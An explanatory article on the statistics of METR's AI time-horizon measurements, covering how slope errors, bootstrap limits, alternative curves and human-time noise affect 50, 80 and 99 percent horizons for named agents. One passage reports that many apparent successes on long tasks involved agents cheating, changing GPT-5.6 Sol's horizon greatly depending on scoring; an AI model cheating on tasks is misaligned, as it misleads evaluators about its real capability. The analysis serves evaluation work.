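Changing each of OpenAI's October success rates by two percentage points moved the 80 percent horizon from 16 minutes up to 34 or down to under four. A curve through two points is an extreme case, but every horizon above 50 percent depends on the slope, and an error in the slope matters more as the success rate rises. Even so, METR's intervals show that the 80 percent horizon can be less uncertain than the 50 percent horizon for the strongest agents.

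### From an error in the slope to an error in the horizon

Taking logarithms of the success curve's formula gives the horizon t_p at any success rate p:

ln(t_p) = ln(h) − ln(p/(1 − p)) / β

At 50 percent the odds are 1, their logarithm is zero and the slope drops out. At higher success rates, a small error in β changes ln(t_p) by roughly that error multiplied by

ln(p/(1 − p)) / β²

If the slope is 0.85 with a standard error of 0.12, the logarithm of the 80 percent horizon has a standard error of 0.23, which is the log-odds at 80 percent (1.386) divided by 0.85² and multiplied by 0.12. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.45, each way, and e^0.45 is about 1.6. Uncertainty in the slope alone therefore makes the 80 percent horizon uncertain by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction.

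| Success rate | Approximate factor, either way | Shorter by up to | Longer by up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 4.5 | 7.9 | 3.2 |

The last two columns use the slopes at the ends of the 95 percent interval, 0.61 and 1.09, instead of the approximation. The horizon can fall further than it can rise because the gap grows faster as the slope gets shallower. With a slope of 0.59 and the same standard error, the approximate factor at 80 percent is 2.6 instead of 1.6.

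### When the 50 percent horizon is the less certain one

The 50 percent horizon also has an error. If it were unrelated to the error in the slope, the two would add up, and the 80 percent horizon would always have a wider interval than the 50 percent horizon. A typical METR interval for a 50 percent horizon runs from half to twice the estimate, so the upper end is four times the lower end. Adding the error from the slope above would raise that ratio to 5.2 at 80 percent and 27 at 99 percent.

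But the two errors are related. The variance of ln(t_p) is

σ_h² + k²σ_β² + 2kρσ_hσ_β

Here σ_h is the standard error of ln(h), σ_β is the standard error of the slope, k is the multiplier ln(p/(1 − p))/β², and ρ is the correlation between the errors in ln(h) and β. When ρ is negative, the last term is also negative, so the 80 percent horizon can be more certain than the 50 percent horizon.

For an agent whose 50 percent horizon is near the length of the suite's longest tasks, that horizon and the curve's steepness are probably negatively correlated. If a bootstrap sample includes several long tasks that the agent passed, the fitted curve becomes flatter and the 50 percent horizon longer. The flatter slope shortens the 80 percent horizon, while the longer 50 percent horizon lengthens it, so the two effects partly cancel. The curve moves least at the task lengths where data are plentiful.

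Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an encyclopedia-style page, lists both intervals for six agents, copied from METR's TH1.1 data file in October 2026. Each ratio below is the upper end of an interval divided by its lower end.

| Agent | 50 percent horizon, 95% interval | Ratio | 80 percent horizon, 95% interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.7 to 10.4 h | 3.9 | 21 min to 1 h 45 min | 5.0 |
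| GPT-5.4 | 3.1 to 12.8 h | 4.1 | 24 min to 1 h 49 min | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.3 to 13.6 h | 4.1 | 32 min to 2 h 12 min | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 to 11.6 h | 3.0 | 52 min to 2 h 39 min | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 to 60.6 h | 11.4 | 27 min to 2 h 50 min | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 8.5 to 55.1 h | 6.5 | 1.6 to 6.7 h | 4.2 |

For the four agents with 50 percent horizons of five to six and a half hours, the two intervals are about equally wide, or the 80 percent interval is slightly wider. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, whose 50 percent horizons are about 12 and 17 hours in the same data, the 50 percent interval is much the wider one. (Cotra gives 66 hours as the upper end for Opus 4.6, but at this width the difference hardly matters.)

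The Opus 4.6 figures show how strong the cancellation can be. If its slope of 0.59 had a standard error of 0.12 and the errors were unrelated, the ratio at 80 percent would be about 22. The published ratio is 6.3, which would require a correlation of about −0.66. With that standard error and correlation, the curve is most certain at about an hour and a half of human time, where it predicts success on 77 percent of runs. The 80 percent horizon is close to that point, so its interval is much narrower than the 99 percent horizon's, which would run from under two seconds to almost four minutes.

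The upper end for Opus 4.6 is so high because few tasks were too hard for it. Cotra counts 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. The model's flat slope also raises the upper end, because a small rise in a flat curve moves the point where it crosses 50 percent to much longer tasks. Mythos Preview's steeper slope, about 0.8, may be why its interval is narrower than Opus 4.6's despite its longer horizon.

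Adding long tasks to the suite narrows the interval. On TH1.0, METR estimated Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon at four hours 49 minutes, with an interval from one hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end was more than four times the estimate. On TH1.1, which has more long tasks, the upper end was 2.3 times the estimate, according to METR's announcement of the suite.

A comparison of the 50 and 80 percent horizons should also use figures from a single agent. Metavert relays a summary from METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 that gives the best public models a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about an hour and a half. The 12-hour figure matches Opus 4.6, but the 80 percent figure, with its interval of 50 minutes to two hours 40 minutes, matches Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each is the longest public horizon at its threshold, so dividing one by the other would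 give a ratio of about 8 that describes neither model.

### What the bootstrap covers

METR's intervals mainly reflect which tasks were sampled, so they are much too wide to show how far results would vary if METR ran the same tasks again. When METR moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, it ran five agents on the TH1.0 tasks with both. The 50 percent horizons changed by 5 to 35 percent, and part of that came from the software, since GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better on Vivaria. Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 to 270 minutes, a small change compared with its interval, which runs from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

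In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa says that the error bars are a bit smaller for relative comparisons between agents, because models tend to find the same tasks hard. He still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent ahead of the previous best. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 80 percent horizon is 1.7 times GPT-5.4's, but the published intervals alone can't show whether that lead would hold on different tasks.

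Removing the public tasks from TH1.1 shows the kind of variation the bootstrap is meant to capture. These tasks are one of the 66 single-step tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. Barry reports in a March 2026 note for METR that removing them usually changes 50 percent horizons by 5 to 10 percent. The 80 percent horizons generally change more, and for many recent models they fall. The exception at 50 percent is Opus 4.6, whose horizon falls by 40 percent. Its 80 percent horizon falls by 27 percent.

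Four RE-Bench tasks account for almost all of the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 on the public tasks. Opus 4.5 never solved one of them, which involves training a small chat model by reinforcement learning, and solved the other three in 25 to 50 percent of runs. Opus 4.6 solved three of the four every time and the last in 86 percent of runs. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry thinks the scores are legitimate because the tasks reward optimisation, which Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks. A few tasks of one type can evidently change a leading model's horizon by hours. Both private-only horizons (7 hours 11 minutes, and 51 minutes) are within the intervals in the table.

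A bootstrap can only resample tasks in the suite, so horizons can move further than the intervals suggest if METR changes how it chooses tasks. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a 50 percent horizon of 8.5 minutes on TH1.0, with an interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. On TH1.1 its horizon was 3.6 minutes, below the old interval, even though the suites share most of their tasks. METR suspects that the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Both horizons also lie in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with human time, so a small change in results can move the horizon a long way.

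The interval also doesn't cover decisions about scoring. Metavert reports that METR judged at least 16 percent of apparent successes on TH1.1 tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50 percent horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if METR leaves out runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust and gave no 80 percent horizon. Counting cheating on long tasks as success wouldn't necessarily lengthen an 80 percent horizon, because the extra successes flatten the curve.

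### Other curves through the same results

The bootstrap refits a logistic curve every time, so it can't show how much the horizon depends on that choice. Barry's comparison of about a dozen methods can. Besides the common slope, the capped curve and the Weibull curve, he tried three further approaches:

- The Cauchy curve, 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, approaches 100 percent very slowly as tasks get shorter, so an occasional failure on an easy task hardly disturbs it.
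- Fitting by squared error instead of likelihood keeps the logistic or Cauchy shape but reduces the cost of a confident mistake.
- Local methods assume no overall shape. The simplest takes the average success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. Such an average can rise again as tasks get longer, so it may cross 80 percent more than once.

For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods give horizons that differ by a factor of about 1.5 at 50 percent and 2 at 80 percent, and METR's standard fit is near one end of both ranges. Across recent models, Barry's alternatives lower 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. They could therefore raise Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon from an hour and ten minutes to as much as two hours 20 minutes. That is still below the published interval's upper end of two hours 50 minutes, but this isn't a firm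 limit, because an interval calculated from one of the other curves would probably be higher too. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* claims a tenfold overestimate, which is much larger than any of these differences.

Some of the disagreement between curves comes from errors in the human times. When Barry applied his noise correction to five of the methods, their 80 percent horizons for Opus 4.6 went from between about 67 and 96 minutes to between 74 and 90 minutes. The range of 50 percent horizons narrowed more, from between 8 hours 20 minutes and 12 hours to between about 7 and 8 hours, although one of the local methods had to be dropped because some of its noisier fits never crossed 50 percent. The correction is very uncertain, so this agreement doesn't make the corrected horizons accurate.

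Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, but METR wanted a method that readers could easily understand, and the suite has too few tasks to support more than one or two extra parameters. Reproducing the analysis also takes around 300,000 fits, mostly for the bootstrap, so a slower method would add a lot of computing time.

Nguyen and Fithian also use a score that can check an 80 percent horizon without relying on the slope. It adds a penalty of 0.8 for every failure on a task shorter than the proposed horizon and 0.2 for every pass on a longer one. A task that the agent passes exactly 80 percent of the time adds the same average penalty whether it is shorter or longer than the proposed horizon, so the total is lowest, on average, at the true 80 percent horizon.

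Here is the score for the invented agent with six tasks and 36 runs, whose fitted 80 percent horizon was 7.9 minutes.

| Proposed horizon | Failures on shorter tasks | Passes on longer tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 minutes | 0 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 4 to 16 minutes | 1 | 7 | 2.2 |
| 16 to 64 minutes | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Every horizon between 4 and 16 minutes ties for the best score, including the fitted value of 7.9 minutes, and a horizon of two minutes scores almost as well. Any greater precision in the fitted value comes from the assumed shape of the curve. With real data, the score should use tasks left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian also average the score over success rates from 75 to 85 percent, because it is noisy at a single rate.

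### Carrying uncertain human times through to the horizon

In the November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times, which METR's bootstrap leaves out, when estimating the horizons and the trend. Random errors in these times widen the intervals by only 14 percent, because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If that percentage also applies on a logarithmic scale and at 80 percent, the interval for Opus 4.6 widens from 27 minutes–2 hours 50 minutes to 24 minutes–about 3 hours 10 minutes. The same errors also flatten the success curve, which a wider interval doesn't correct, so the middle of the interval should probably move up as well.

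Errors shared by all tasks matter much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changes the horizon by a factor of 2.3 at every success rate. The 80 percent horizon of Opus 4.6, an hour and ten minutes, would be 30 minutes if the reference person worked 2.3 times faster than METR's participants, and two hours 41 minutes if that person worked 2.3 times slower. Counting the failed human attempts can only lengthen the horizon, and would raise it to between an hour and a half and an hour and 43 minutes.

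The rate of progress is far less sensitive to systematic error. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally raises or lowers the whole trend without changing its steepness. The error also cancels when comparing two agents on the same suite, but not when a manager uses the horizon to decide whether an agent can take over a job that their own staff finish in an hour. For that decision, the staff's speed relative to METR's participants matters more than whether the interval is 14 percent wider.

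### Why METR publishes no 99 percent horizon

Kwa says that tasks where reliability is critical and errors are hard to detect need success rates of 98 percent or more. The formula can produce a 99 percent horizon for any agent, but METR declines to publish one. METR explains on its time-horizon page that an accurate measurement would require many more tasks. These would have to be very short, which would make them harder to design and time. The result would also be more sensitive to the method and to broken tasks.

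A simple calculation shows how much the method matters. The curves below all have a 50 percent horizon of eight hours and an 80 percent horizon of one hour and 38 minutes. The cumulative normal curve is another standard S-shaped curve.

| Curve | 90 percent horizon | 99 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative normal | 42 min | 5.9 min |
| Logistic | 38 min | 2.4 min |
| Weibull | 34 min | 1.2 min |
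| Cauchy | 14 min | effectively zero |

Estimates from the Cauchy curve deserve little weight because Barry's cross-validation doesn't favour it. But the logistic and Weibull curves predict unseen results about equally well, and their 99 percent horizons differ by a factor of two even when their 50 and 80 percent horizons are identical. Not knowing the exact slope adds to this uncertainty.

A direct measurement would avoid the choice of curve, but it takes a lot of tasks. Suppose an agent passes every one of n different tasks of about the same length. To rule out a success rate below 99 percent with 95 percent confidence, n must satisfy

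0.99^n ≤ 0.05

The smallest such n is 299, which agrees with Kwa's estimate of about 300 tasks for each range of task lengths. Success on all 66 of METR's single-step tasks would only show that the agent's failure rate is below 4.4 percent. Running those 66 tasks more often wouldn't help much, because repeated runs of the same task usually give the same result.

An agent with a true success rate of 99.5 percent has only a 22 percent chance of passing all 299 tasks. Measuring a failure rate of 1 percent to within plus or minus half a percentage point takes about 1,500 tasks, more than six times as many as TH1.1 contains. With a slope of 0.85, the resulting 99 percent horizon could still be 1.6 times too long or 2.3 times too short, which is about as precise as METR's current 50 percent horizons. All 1,500 tasks would need to be close to the agent's 99 percent horizon, which nobody knows in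 advance. Starting with 300 tasks in each of three neighbouring ranges of task length would already require 900 tasks.

The tasks must also be very different from one another. Kwa warns that a suite of similar tasks might miss the kind the agent fails at in real use. METR included its existing short tasks to measure early models such as GPT-2, and didn't design them for this purpose. Whether those models had a horizon of half a second or three seconds made no difference to the trend. Kwa also considers these tasks lower in quality than some other easy benchmarks.

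Broken tasks are the other obstacle. If 0.5 percent of tasks reject every correct answer, an agent has to pass 80.4 percent of the sound tasks to score 80 percent overall, which shortens its measured 80 percent horizon by about 3 percent. Its measured 99 percent horizon falls by more than half, because it has to pass 99.5 percent of the sound tasks to score 99 percent overall. If 2 percent of tasks are broken, no agent can score above 98 percent, so every agent's measured 99 percent horizon is zero. Few task suites have been checked well enough to rule out faults at that level.

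At high success rates, an observed failure rate is more informative than a calculated horizon. If an agent attempts 200 varied ten-minute tasks once each and fails three, its observed failure rate is 1.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 4.3 percent. This gives users a realistic range without assuming anything about tasks of other lengths.

### What to state with an 80 percent horizon

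Current suites can measure an 80 percent horizon, but a single number leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. The table shows a fuller report for Opus 4.6.

| Information | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Suite and curve | TH1.1, logistic curve with the model's own slope of 0.59 |
| Estimate and 95 percent interval | 1 h 10 min (27 min to 2 h 50 min) |
| Estimate with the common slope | 1 h 36 min |
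| Highest estimate from other reasonable curves | about 2 h 20 min |
| Estimate without the public tasks | 51 min |
| Estimate after correcting for noise in human times | 1 h 16 min |
| Uncertainty from the choice of reference person | a factor of 2.3 either way |

A complete report would also give the number of tasks and task families within a factor of two of the horizon, how many of those tasks have measured human times, and the agent's observed success rate on those tasks. It would explain how reviewers scored runs in which the agent cheated. It should also say that the 80 percent refers to one run of a randomly chosen task of that length, since an agent may pass some tasks at its 80 percent horizon every time and others never.

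The right figure to use depends on how serious a mistake would be. Someone choosing between agents can compare the central estimates, preferably calculated with the same slope and reported with an interval for the difference. Someone who will lose money whenever success falls below 80 percent should plan around the lower end of the interval (27 minutes for Opus 4.6) and then test the agent on their own tasks.
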